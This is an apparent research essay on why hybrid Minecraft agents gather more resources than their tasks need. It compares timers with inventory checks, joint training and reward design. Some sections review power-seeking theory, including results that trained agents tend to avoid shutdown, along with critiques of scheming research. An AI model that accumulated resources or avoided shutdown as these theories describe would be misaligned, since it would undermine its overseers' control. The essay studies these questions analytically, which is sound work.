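STEVE-1 switched promptly when the goal changed, as one would expect from its runs with unrelated instructions, but it didn't switch by itself when it had enough wood. It gathered for as long as the first goal lasted, and the researchers had chosen that length in advance.

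Whether the extra logs were surplus depends on the task. Lifshitz and colleagues didn't ask for a particular number of planks, and in the tower task more dirt meant a taller tower. The runs are good evidence about what ends a subgoal, but weaker evidence about waste.

### An example with three logs

In an invented example, a task needs three logs, the agent starts with none, and the controller gathers one log every five seconds. The planner correctly sets a subgoal of three logs. If the interface keeps that subgoal active for a fixed 60 seconds, the agent ends up with 12 logs, nine more than it needs. If a program instead checks the inventory every five seconds and stops the controller once there are at least three logs, the same planner and controller produce a surplus of at most one, because a fourth log may arrive just before the check.

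A few variations show what the surplus depends on:

| Stop condition | Seconds per log | Logs gathered | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 60 seconds | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| After 60 seconds | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| After 15 seconds | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Inventory check every 30 seconds | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Inventory check every 5 seconds | 5 | 3 or 4 | 0 or 1 |

If a subgoal runs for a fixed $T$ seconds and requires $r$ logs, a controller that takes $\tau$ seconds per log collects a surplus of $\lfloor T/\tau \rfloor - r$ logs, or zero if it falls short. A faster controller therefore collects a larger surplus. If the subgoal instead ends when an inventory check, run every $\Delta$ seconds, finds enough logs, the surplus can't exceed $\Delta/\tau$, whatever the value of $T$.

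When a timer ends the subgoal, a more skilled controller can therefore collect a larger surplus. In the two-minute tests, GOAP, the controller in Optimus-2, averaged 15.0 logs and STEVE-1 averaged 11.0. At those rates, a 60-second subgoal would yield about 7.5 logs with GOAP and 5.5 with STEVE-1. For a three-log task, replacing STEVE-1 with GOAP would raise the average surplus from about 2.5 logs to about 4.5. Someone who saw only those totals would probably attribute the surplus to the new controller, although the timer caused it in both cases.

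The 15-second timer that looks ideal in the table works only if every log takes exactly five seconds. If the agent has to walk to a second tree, it runs out of time with two logs and can't make the pickaxe. An inventory check, unlike a timer, adapts to delays like this.

### How JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 end a subgoal

How much of this applies to real agents depends on their stop conditions, which their papers describe only in part.

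JARVIS-1 has the information needed to check exactly whether it has gathered enough logs. The required number is kept in its own field, and the game environment reports the type and quantity of the items in each of the 36 inventory slots. STEVE-1's only view of the game is the screen, but the surrounding program can read the inventory. Wang and colleagues do not specify the rule that ends a mining subgoal. The most natural reading is that a program compares the inventory with the number in the field, since the number would otherwise have little use for mining. If the program checks often, JARVIS-1 should rarely end up with more than about one log beyond the number the planner requested.

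Even an exact check can go wrong. If the agent holds two logs and the plan contains "mine 3 logs", the program could wait until the inventory shows three logs or until the agent has gathered three more. If the task needs three in total, the second rule leaves two extra logs. Item names could also cause errors, because JARVIS-1's prompts refer to a "log" while its task list distinguishes oak, birch, acacia and other kinds. A check that counted only oak logs would keep an agent chopping in a birch forest until its time ran out.

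Optimus-1's reflector judges progress from two images. In the prompt that Li and colleagues print, GPT-4V receives one from before the subgoal began and one of the current screen. If the subgoal isn't done, GPT-4V chooses between continuing and replanning based on the agent's health, hunger and surroundings, such as whether it has ended up in the ocean. GPT-4V could read the number of logs off the bottom of the screen, but the prompt has no instruction to do so and the answer has no field for a count. An agent with three logs could be marked "done" just as well as one with 30.

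One of their illustrations shows the reflector checking a subgoal to obtain ten logs. Partway through, GPT-4V classifies the task as going well but unfinished, and the controller carries on. The reflector can therefore take a quantity into account in principle, but one correct answer, given when the agent clearly needed more wood, doesn't show how accurately it detects when the agent has ten logs.

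Li and colleagues don't report how often the reflector runs, but their timings give indirect evidence. Optimus-1 took 18.65 seconds on average to make a stick from an empty inventory, including the time to find a tree. At three seconds per log, it could have chopped at most six logs in that time, and realistically fewer. So on this task, at least, the interface can't usually have left the agent chopping for a minute. Either the reflector runs every few seconds or some other check ends the subgoal sooner. The average for a wooden pickaxe was 57.7 seconds, which sets a much looser limit of 19 logs.

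The reflector greatly improves Optimus-1's success rate. In one set of tests, Optimus-1 completed 26% of stone tasks and no iron tasks with only a planner. Adding the reflector, but not the recipe graph or the stored experience, raised those figures to 47% and 18%. The gain presumably came from detecting failures and getting the agent out of trouble. A reflector that also detected excess gathering would have scored almost no higher on these tests.

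### Masks and imagined images instead of text

If text loses information on the way to the controller, a different kind of message might lose less. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ROCKET-1* that how the planner and controller communicate limits what the agent can do. They say text describes locations badly. When several sheep are on the screen, it takes a long sentence to pick out one of them.

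ROCKET-1's interface marks the target on the screen. GPT-4o, which accepts images, breaks the task into interactions with objects. A second model, Molmo, points to the object in the current frame, and a third, SAM-2, outlines it and tracks it across frames. The controller receives each frame with this outline as an extra layer, called a mask, plus a code for the type of interaction, such as mining or approaching.

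On 12 short tasks that required interacting with a particular object, ROCKET-1 succeeded 82% of the time when Molmo chose the targets and 95% when a skilled human player did. STEVE-1, with instructions written by people, managed 19%. Cai and colleagues also compared whole agents on longer tasks:

| Agent | What the controller receives | Wooden pickaxe | Shears | Diamond | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
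| DEPS | Text | 95% | 15% | 2% | 15% |
| MineDreamer with the DEPS planner | Imagined images | 95% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |
| ROCKET-1 | Masks | 100% | 45% | 25% | 75% |

ROCKET-1's lead can't be credited to the interface alone, because its planner and controller also differ from those of DEPS. The first two agents make a fairer comparison, since they share a planner and Cai and colleagues list STEVE-1 as the controller for both. But their results differ only in that one got three steaks in 20 attempts and the other got none, which could easily be luck.

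A mask could reduce surplus because it can refer to a single block. When the log breaks, the mask's target is gone, and the planner has to choose another. The planner, which can read the inventory, would then control how many logs the agent gathers. In practice the mask might cover the whole trunk, and the agent could fell the tree before anything interrupted it. Training also hid the mask in 75% of frames so that the controller would learn to infer its target from the preceding 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. The controller might therefore go on to the next log by itself after the mask had disappeared. At three seconds per log, it could gather about two extra logs in that time.

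Frequent messages from the planner slow the agent down. With a new target from Molmo every three frames and no SAM-2, the agent ran at 0.9 frames per second, far below the game's 20. With a new target every 30 frames, it ran ten times faster but almost never succeeded. Adding the largest version of SAM-2 restored the success rate at 2.4 frames per second. Looking up a number in the inventory takes almost no computation by comparison, so an agent that needs a large model to decide when to stop is using a lot of computation for something simple code can do.

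*MineDreamer* keeps pictures as the goal but makes them more specific. It generates an image of what the agent should see next, based on the instruction and the current screen, whereas STEVE-1's prior produces a generic vector for "chop a tree". MineDreamer also generates new images as the agent progresses. This helps the controller follow instructions more steadily, but each image can take seconds to produce, and some are unrealistic.

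An imagined image could show the finished state, with three logs in the inventory and the agent turning away from the tree. That would be closer to a real stop condition than anything in STEVE-1's goal embedding. But if the generator only depicts the next step of "chop a tree", it will show the agent collecting a fourth log after the third. A richer image describes the activity better, but something still has to decide when to stop. Some newer agents learn their interface together with the planner and controller, which raises different questions.

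### Two older theories of divided control

Researchers studied the division between a part that gives orders and a part that carries them out long before anyone connected a language model to Minecraft. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) proposed a hierarchy of managers, each of which sets tasks for the sub-managers below it and rewards them. They tested it in a maze, which higher managers saw divided into larger squares, and each manager gave orders such as "go north" to the level below.

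Two rules define the system. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, even if this fails to serve the larger goal. The sub-manager gets nothing if it does something else, even if the larger goal is met. Under information hiding, a sub-manager has no access to the task its manager received from above. Both rules make learning easier, because a low-level part can become good at "go north" without waiting to find out whether going north served the larger goal.

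A controller that cuts 12 logs because "chop a tree" stayed in force for a minute is a good sub-manager by Dayan and Hinton's standard, which is whether it carries out its orders. It followed the instruction it received, which didn't specify that the task needed only three logs. The surplus is the fault of whatever issued the instruction and failed to withdraw it. The comparison has limits, since STEVE-1 learned by imitation and wasn't rewarded for obeying. Dayan and Hinton's orders also had a natural end, because an order to go north was complete once the sub-manager had gone north, whereas "chop a tree" has no such end once the interface has dropped the number of logs.

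The options framework makes the end of an order explicit. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a course of action with three parts:

$$\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of states in which the option can start, $\pi$ is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it ends on reaching state $s$. For "get three logs", the termination condition would be

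$$\beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the inventory in } s \text{ contains at least 3 logs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

STEVE-1 supplies only the policy, $\pi$. The planner roughly supplies the initiation set, $I$, by deciding when to start chopping, and the interface has to supply the termination condition, $\beta$. With a fixed timer, the option ends after a set time, whatever is in the inventory. Sutton and his co-authors allow timeouts for abandoning an option that isn't working, but in the three-log example the timer is the only thing that ends the option, even when it has worked.

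They also show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option whenever switching to another has a higher expected value than carrying on. A Minecraft agent would then stop chopping as soon as crafting planks became more valuable than getting another log. This requires an estimate of each choice's value, which neither JARVIS-1 nor Optimus-1 computes. A controller that remembered its own progress, like the one in *MrSteve*, might gain some of the same benefit without that estimate.

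### Whether a missing stop condition is a tendency

The obvious objection is that a missing stop condition is a bug rather than evidence that the agent tends to acquire resources. If a few lines of code that check the inventory would remove the surplus, then calling the agent acquisitive alarms readers without explaining anything more.

The objection is mostly right, but the definition of an acquisitive tendency is about behaviour, not its cause. An agent with a 60-second timer would chop for the full minute even if it started with three logs, provided the planner still issued the subgoal. It would do the same if each extra log carried a penalty. The agent as a whole would meet the definition, even if neither network did on its own. But the bug gives us no reason to expect the same planner or controller to gather too much in a different system.

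Bugs of this kind may survive because of how developers choose between versions of an agent. A subgoal that ends one log too early blocks every later step, while one that ends nine logs too late usually only delays the agent. Developers who keep the version with the highest success rate will therefore tend to keep long timers and loose checks, even if nobody intends the agent to collect more. JARVIS-1's memory filters plans in a similar way, keeping any plan that obtains the item in time.

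How weak the pressure against surplus is depends on the time limit. In the invented example, nine extra logs take 45 seconds. Optimus-1's limits put that in proportion:

| Task group | Time limit | Share taken by nine extra logs |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 3 minutes | 25% |
| Iron | 10 minutes | 7.5% |
| Diamond | 30 minutes | 2.5% |

However, Li and colleagues report how long each agent takes as well as whether it succeeds. Optimus-1 finished its wood tasks in 47 seconds on average. Another 45 seconds would have nearly doubled that time and made the agent look slow next to the human volunteers, who took 31 seconds. The same delay would hardly be noticeable on diamond tasks, where the agent averaged over 19 minutes.

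There is no direct evidence that anyone selected a stop condition in this way, and the papers on JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 don't describe how the designers arrived at their stop conditions. If the argument is right, agents tuned on half-hour tasks should have looser stop conditions than agents tuned on three-minute ones, and should gather more surplus when both get the same short task.

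## The case that the task explains the gathering

An agent that cuts three logs for a wooden pickaxe is doing what the recipe requires, and a simple script with no learned parts would do the same. According to the task view, the task requires most of the gathering that Minecraft agents do, so the gathering may not reflect any tendency in the planner, the controller or the interface. Most tests of JARVIS-1 and the Optimus agents require the agent to obtain items, and an agent that didn't gather would fail nearly all of them.

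The task can even produce a large surplus. Diamonds lie roughly 50 blocks below the surface, and every block of stone the agent breaks on the way down drops a piece of cobblestone, which the agent picks up automatically. An agent that digs straight down and meets no caves ends up with about 45 pieces, while the recipes for a diamond pickaxe require 11. Any agent that dug the same shaft would have this surplus of about 34, because it comes from the location of the diamonds. So before attributing the surplus to part of the agent, we need to know how much a competent agent with no tendency to accumulate resources would collect.

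Logs are harder to explain this way, because there are no trees on the way down to the diamonds. The task doesn't account for most of the nine logs in the Optimus plan for a diamond pickaxe.

### Whether a tendency belongs to one part

One could also accept that an agent tends to acquire resources but deny that any single part has this tendency. The invented example with three logs best supports this view. In it, a long timer leaves the agent with nine surplus logs, and either shortening the timer or slowing the controller removes all nine. If we attributed to each part the surplus that disappears when we change it, we would count 18 surplus logs instead of nine. The surplus depends on the timer and controller in combination.

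*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function (one score that ranks all outcomes) and no separate module that stores their values. If Minecraft agents are similar, it is a mistake to look for the part that holds the tendency to gather resources.

But unlike organisms, hybrid agents consist of networks that engineers trained separately, and the same controller, STEVE-1, works in JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 and XENON. If a surplus followed STEVE-1 from one agent to the next, calling it a property of the whole agent would hide the controller's role. The whole-agent view is right to the extent that the parts interact as strongly as they do in the timer example, which researchers can measure. A developer can add an inventory check without settling the question.

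### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Another, more general argument is that gathering comes from the structure of the problem. If resources help with almost any goal, agents with very different goals will all gather them. People often cite *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) for this claim, although it proves a result about options rather than resources.

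Their setting is a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Consider an agent that can either shut down or enter a hall that leads to two rooms:

$$\text{shutdown} \leftarrow \text{start} \rightarrow \text{hall} \rightarrow \{\text{room 1},\ \text{room 2}\}$$

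The agent stays for good in whichever of the three end states it reaches, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 2 and 3 among the end states:

| Shutdown | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the hall |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the hall |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the hall |
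| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the hall |

Entering the hall is best in four of the six cases. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of room 1 makes entering the hall best, so the cases that favour shutdown cannot outnumber those that favour the hall. Turner and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that the same holds for any rewards and in much larger environments, as long as the states on one side include a relabelled copy of the states on the other. In this sense, optimal policies for "most" reward functions keep more options open.

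They define the power of a state $s$ as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate, which is close to 1 for a patient agent. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent had no control over where it started. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. The hall has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

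Most of Minecraft's crafting chain depends on wood, so an agent given a randomly chosen item to make will probably start by finding a tree. The theorem helps explain why agents with different tasks begin the same way, but the logs they need for those tasks aren't surplus.

A fourth log adds much less. Turner and colleagues also proved that two states have almost the same power for a patient agent if it can move between them in either direction in a single step. An agent beside a tree is roughly in this position, since it can cut another log at any time and can put one back as a block. The extra log keeps more options open when the agent is about to go deep underground, but a planner might include spares for that trip anyway as insurance. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources.

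### Cloned controllers and prompted planners

The theorem applies to optimal policies, and STEVE-1 isn't one. It imitates recorded play, whether or not the recorded moves were optimal. It also sees only recent screen images, while the theorem assumes the agent knows the full state of the world. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide part of the state.

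The planner is a poor fit for a different reason. It is a language model whose prompt asks for one particular item, so a count of all possible reward functions has little bearing on it. If the item is a wooden pickaxe, it doesn't matter that other goals would require more wood.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) relaxed the requirement of optimality. Its result covers any "retargetable" decision-maker, which roughly means one whose choices can be redirected by changing its goal. A planner seems to qualify, because changing the item in its prompt changes its plan. But this again suggests that most requests will send the agent to a tree, not that it will stay there after it has enough wood.

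*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found no steady rise in power-seeking reasoning as a language model was trained. If the original theorem described language models well, one might expect more reinforcement learning to bring them closer to optimal behaviour and so make them seek more power. The study tested versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different stages of its training, using InstrumentalEval, which Hoscilowicz also used. The share of answers with power-seeking or similar reasoning was 25.0% before the model's preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1% early in the reinforcement learning, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The 46.1% figure is doubtful because the two language models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at that point. The test also measures written answers, which are very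 different from gathering wood.

### What training adds

Designers don't pick goals at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether agents still tend to avoid shutdown under these constraints. They assume that the agent learns a random goal from among all those that would have produced its behaviour in training. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

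Training does not constrain the rewards of states the agent never visited, so the argument about swapping rewards still works there. Krakovna and Kramar proved that if the agent faces a shutdown choice in a new situation, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown, where $n$ is the number of reachable states that a sufficiently patient agent can keep returning to. The minimum share is two thirds with two such states, as in the table, and 99% with 99.

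This makes the result more relevant to trained agents, and the ambiguity between "collect logs" and "collect what the pickaxe needs" is the same kind as in CoinRun. But the proof is about shutdown, and it assumes that the agent learned a goal at all, which is doubtful for a controller that copies actions. It also assumes that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. Minecraft agents often can, for example by dropping logs they were given at the start.

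### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow agrees that random goals favour some choices over others but denies that they generally favour acquiring resources. Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. In one example, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. It will probably wait, because it would have to prefer today's prize to every later one to take it. Gallow therefore finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues did. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's current desires.

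Gallow's main point is that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard anything, since that would delay the milk. A planner that has to make a wooden pickaxe quickly is in the same position, because a fourth log might be useful someday but takes three seconds to cut now.

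Gallow's objection is weaker for the first few logs. Gallow assumes that how much the agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. Minecraft tasks don't fit this assumption, because so many of them need wood. The objection is stronger for spare logs, which take time to gather and may never be used.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had four states in the example above, it would contain four of the six end states, and most ways of distributing the rewards would favour going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would value the four states alike, but then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states. The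 same problem arises in Minecraft, where someone has to decide whether holding three logs and holding four are different outcomes.

A defender of the theorem could answer that it was never meant for stakes as small as a few spare logs. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

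### Reading motives into anecdotes

Even if the theory applied, striking episodes would be poor evidence of an acquisitive tendency. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. One chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurs, comparing it with a control condition, stating what would count as evidence, and avoiding unjustified talk of beliefs and desires.

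Jucys and colleagues saw the VPT agent throw away its logs and go looking for trees only twice in more than 500 episodes, which is weak evidence that the agent is obsessed with chopping. A useful control would be to start the agent with something irrelevant, such as dirt. If it dropped the dirt just as often, the behaviour would have more to do with an unfamiliar inventory than with wood. The two episodes do show that the behaviour is possible, which matters if rare failures are dangerous.

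Summerfield and colleagues also point out that chance alone produces some mistakes, so perfect behaviour is the wrong baseline. An agent with one log too many may have picked up the extra one by walking past it. A scripted agent that does the same task under the same stop condition is a better comparison.

### How the task view could turn out to be wrong

Defenders of the task view have to say in advance which spares are reasonable, because the view would explain nothing if they could call every extra log a sensible spare. The view then predicts that, apart from occasional accidents, the surplus should disappear when the agent already has the items, has no use for them or loses something by gathering them. For example, an agent that starts with a crafting table, two sticks and three planks shouldn't cut any logs for a wooden pickaxe.

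VPT's usual behaviour with supplied logs and STEVE-1's restraint under unrelated instructions both fit this prediction, but neither experiment put a price on gathering.

Thorstad describes an agent outside Minecraft that kept gathering when it should have slowed down. It trained where trees were plentiful and learned to chop them as fast as possible, which led to deforestation in new environments. Thorstad thinks that many failures like this depend on the systems being very simple and, like Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, expects language models to be less prone to them. In a hybrid agent, that expectation applies only to the planner, while the controller does the chopping.

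## What changes when planner and controller are trained together

Different teams trained JARVIS-1's planner and controller for different purposes, so it makes sense to ask which of them causes a surplus. In some newer Minecraft agents, a single network writes the plan and presses the keys. In others, two networks train together on the same data. If such an agent cuts too many logs, it may not be possible to attribute the surplus to the planner or the controller separately.

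When the planner and controller are trained together, the question becomes which stage of training taught the agent to gather more than it needs. This question still makes sense because two skills can share a network but learn from different data towards different targets.

### What the parts share

The revised version of *Optimus-3* combines planning, reflection and action in one model. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write a command, such as mining the oak log at a certain point on the screen, and then carry it out. *TaskFrame* (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps two networks but passes vectors between them and trains them jointly at the end. *JARVIS-VLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has no planner. It trains a single vision-language model that takes a short instruction and recent screen images and outputs key presses.

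| Agent | What planning and control share | Learned by imitation | Learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus-3 | One model, with some weights in common | All skills at first, and actions throughout | Planning, perception and reflection |
| OpenHA | All weights | Commands and actions | Nothing |
| TaskFrame | Goal embeddings and the last stage of training | Plans at first, and actions throughout | Plans |
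| JARVIS-VLA | No separate planner | Actions | Nothing |

None of the four rewards the actions themselves. That is least obvious for Optimus-3, which uses reinforcement learning heavily. In this agent, a small text classifier sends each request to one of five groups of weights, called experts, for planning, perception, locating objects, reflection or action. Every request also passes through a shared expert, so the output of a layer is

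$$h = x + E_{\text{shared}}(x) + E_{\text{task}}(x),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input. The researchers first train the shared expert by imitation on all the skills. They then freeze it, copy it to create the task experts, and train each copy on its own skill. Planning, perception and reflection go on to reinforcement learning, while the action expert learns only by imitation. Since the shared expert no longer changes by then, the reward for good plans has no obvious route into the actions.

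Sharing weights still has an effect. A version of Optimus-3 trained only on recorded actions succeeded in 3% of diamond tasks, compared with 15% for the full model, and the researchers credit the shared expert with transferring knowledge between skills. Habits could presumably transfer the same way. If the first-stage plans call for too much wood, the action expert might pick up some of that tendency because it starts as a copy of the shared expert, but nobody has measured this.

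The controller view also remains plausible, because these agents have much the same origins as STEVE-1. All four learned partly from OpenAI's recordings of human play. Optimus-3 still uses VPT to turn its output into key presses, and part of its action data came from STEVE-1 carrying out plans. JARVIS-VLA's training data included 3 million frames from VPT and JARVIS-1 agents. An agent that doesn't use STEVE-1 can therefore still learn its habits from recordings of it, although no one has checked whether those habits include surplus gathering.

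JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA also craft items by moving the mouse through the game's menus, whereas JARVIS-1 crafts with ready-made commands. A controller that has learned to craft through the menus could cause a surplus of planks or crafting tables as well as logs.

### Planners rewarded for matching a reference plan

Reinforcement learning could teach a planner to order too much if the reward favours such plans. The rewards in Optimus-3 and TaskFrame both compare the planner's output with a reference, so the planner can learn any excess in that reference.

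In *Optimus-3*, the planner writes out its reasoning before its plan, and the reward scores both:

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[r_m \in G] + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_n = y_n^{\text{ref}}]$$

The first sum is the share of the $M$ reasoning steps $r_m$ that agree with the recipe graph $G$, and the second is the share of the $N$ plan steps $y_n$ that match the reference plan. On 103 test plans, the underlying model scored 5% before any Minecraft training, 79% after imitation, 86% after further imitation of written reasoning, and 94% after reinforcement learning.

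The reference plans come from the recipe graph that the researchers built for Optimus-1. That graph is probably also the source of the mistaken nine logs in the Optimus-2 plan for a diamond pickaxe. If the error is still in the graph, a planner loses credit for correctly writing "3 logs" and gets it for writing "9 logs". Some of the 94% would then reflect how well the planner had learned the mistake. Correcting the graph would no longer be enough, because the wrong amount would also be in the planner's weights.

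TaskFrame's references come from recordings of human play that annotators divided into steps. Its reward has one part for the number of steps and another for their order:

$$R = 0.3\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\hat{k}-k|}{k}\right) + 0.7\;\mathbf{1}[\hat{k}=k]\,\big(0.8\,S_{\text{dep}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{conv}}\big)$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the number of steps in the plan and $k$ the number in the reference. $S_{\text{dep}}$ is the share of necessary orderings that the plan satisfies, such as getting wood before making planks. $S_{\text{conv}}$ measures how closely the plan matches the player's order for steps that could go in any order. Wang and colleagues give necessary orderings four times the weight because a player's sequence is often one of several that would work.

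The reward makes no allowance for unnecessary steps. Suppose a player's recording has five steps, including an unnecessary trip to a second tree. A plan that copies all five in order scores 1. A four-step plan that skips the trip scores 0.8 for its length and nothing for its order, for a total of 0.24. If the recording has only the four necessary steps, a plan that adds the trip scores about 0.23. The planner therefore learns to be as efficient or inefficient as the recorded players.

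The quantity in a step doesn't directly affect the reward, which counts steps rather than items. A plan with "mine 9 logs" could score as well as one with "mine 3 logs" if the program matches both to the same reference step.

So far, the reward has changed TaskFrame's planner only slightly. Imitation raised its accuracy on 250 step-ordering questions from 23.2% to 38.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 40.0%, or three more correct answers. Any excess in its plans would more likely come from the imitation stage.

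### Subgoals as reasoning steps or vectors

Joint training also changes what passes between planner and controller. Wang and colleagues first compared several kinds of command in OpenHA, using separate networks to carry them out, on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. They ran each task at least three times. These are the average success rates, along with those of two single models:

| What the planner passes on | Movement, mining and similar | Menus | Combat |
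|---|---|---|---|
| A skill in words, such as "chop down trees" | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| A movement, such as "go forward" | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| An action, an object and its position on the screen | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| A learned code with no wording | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Nothing (one model writes key presses as text) | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| Nothing (OpenHA's final model, trained on several kinds of command) | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |

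Skills described in words, the kind of subgoal that JARVIS-1 gives STEVE-1, had the lowest average across the 800 tasks (first column). But they did best at chopping down trees, with 95% success, so the average is a poor guide to how well an interface works for gathering wood.

OpenHA then moves the command inside the model. The model writes a command $A$ and uses it as a reasoning step when it chooses the action $a$:

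$$P(A, a \mid \text{ins}, \text{obs}) = P(A \mid \text{ins}, \text{obs})\; P(a \mid \text{ins}, \text{obs}, A)$$

The instruction ("ins") and the screen image ("obs") appear in both factors, so the model still has the original request when it chooses a key press. That includes any quantity, such as the 3 in "3 logs", which JARVIS-1 loses on the way. The model also writes a new command before each action in this mode, so an old command can't last for a minute. In principle, OpenHA removes two of the interface problems that could cause a surplus.

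But the commands in the paper's examples have no place for a quantity, and the model learned them from recordings that a program had labelled using fixed rules. The model could write a sensible command and still keep chopping because the recorded players did. In the second factor, the action depends on the image as well as the command, so a readable command is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems.

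TaskFrame's interface is harder to read. Its planner ends each subgoal with a special marker, and the network's internal state at that point becomes the goal embedding. A person can read "chop a tree" in the plan, but the controller receives the embedding instead of the text, and the embedding also depends on the image, the overall task and the earlier steps.

That vector could in principle encode what the wood is for, which STEVE-1's goal embedding leaves out. However, in joint training Wang and colleagues compute it from one image and one short instruction, without the overall task, so the controller isn't trained to use information about the wood's purpose. The planner also computes the vectors only once, at the start of the task, so they can't reflect that the inventory has since filled up.

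Joint training adjusts the controller and a small set of added weights in the planner so that together they predict what human players did. If the players usually cut several extra logs after an instruction like "chop a tree", the vector for that subgoal could come to represent prolonged chopping, even though the plan's text stayed the same. Comparing the plan with the recipe would then not reveal the extra logs. This is an inference from how the training works, and the published tests don't measure this effect.

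The goal vector strongly affects behaviour. On tasks that involved killing an animal or a zombie, TaskFrame succeeded 51% of the time with the right goal, 25% with an empty one and 13% with one from a different task. Mining success was 96%, but each mining test put the agent in a chamber lined with the target block and counted the first block as success, so the tests couldn't show whether the agent would stop mining after that.

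### Reward for finished items

A different kind of agent is needed to test the worry that rewarding finished items makes every part of a model acquisitive. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, describe CrossHA, a follow-up to OpenHA from the same team. One model chooses at each step whether to use a high-level command or direct key presses, and its final stage of training maximises

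$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{success} - \lambda \cdot \text{tokens}\big].$$

Success is 1 if the whole attempt achieves the task and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the pieces of text and action codes the model produces, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for them. CrossHA was trained on 30 tasks in this stage. In one comparison, its average success rate on the full set of more than 800 tasks was 54.6%, against 31.5% for OpenHA. A separate table gives 49.1% for tasks outside its training.

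When the planner and controller are trained together, the same reward trains both the planner's choice of command and the controller's choice of keys. If CrossHA gathered too much, no one could tell from its structure whether the planner or the controller had learned to do so.

The reward itself mostly discourages surplus, because producing the actions for an extra log uses tokens, which lowers the reward, and earns nothing once the agent has enough. Trying for an extra log is worthwhile only if it makes success more likely. In the earlier example of ordering spares for a three-log task, trying for a fourth log raises the chance of success by 31 percentage points, a fifth by 12 and a sixth by 4. If the tokens for each extra log lowered the reward by 0.05, the reward would favour trying for five logs.

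The model could then keep gathering spare items as insurance even where it no longer makes sense, such as in a forest where chopping never fails. The reward would have produced an acquisitive tendency despite having no term for quantity. This remains a hypothesis, since He and colleagues measured success and not leftover items.

CrossHA also has an earlier training stage that rewards the model for producing the same action as the recorded player. Although this is reinforcement learning, it has the same weakness as imitation, because the model is rewarded for an unnecessary swing of the axe if the player made one.

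HiSTEVE 1.0 (October 2026) rewards only its controller, and leaves its GPT-4o planner as it is. For an item $g$, Tang and colleagues count an attempt as complete when

$$N_t(g) - N_0(g) \ge \delta_g,$$

where $N_t$ is the number the agent holds at time $t$, $N_0$ is the number it started with and $\delta_g$ is the required increase. Items beyond the threshold earn nothing more, which is stricter than VPT's reward for up to eight logs.

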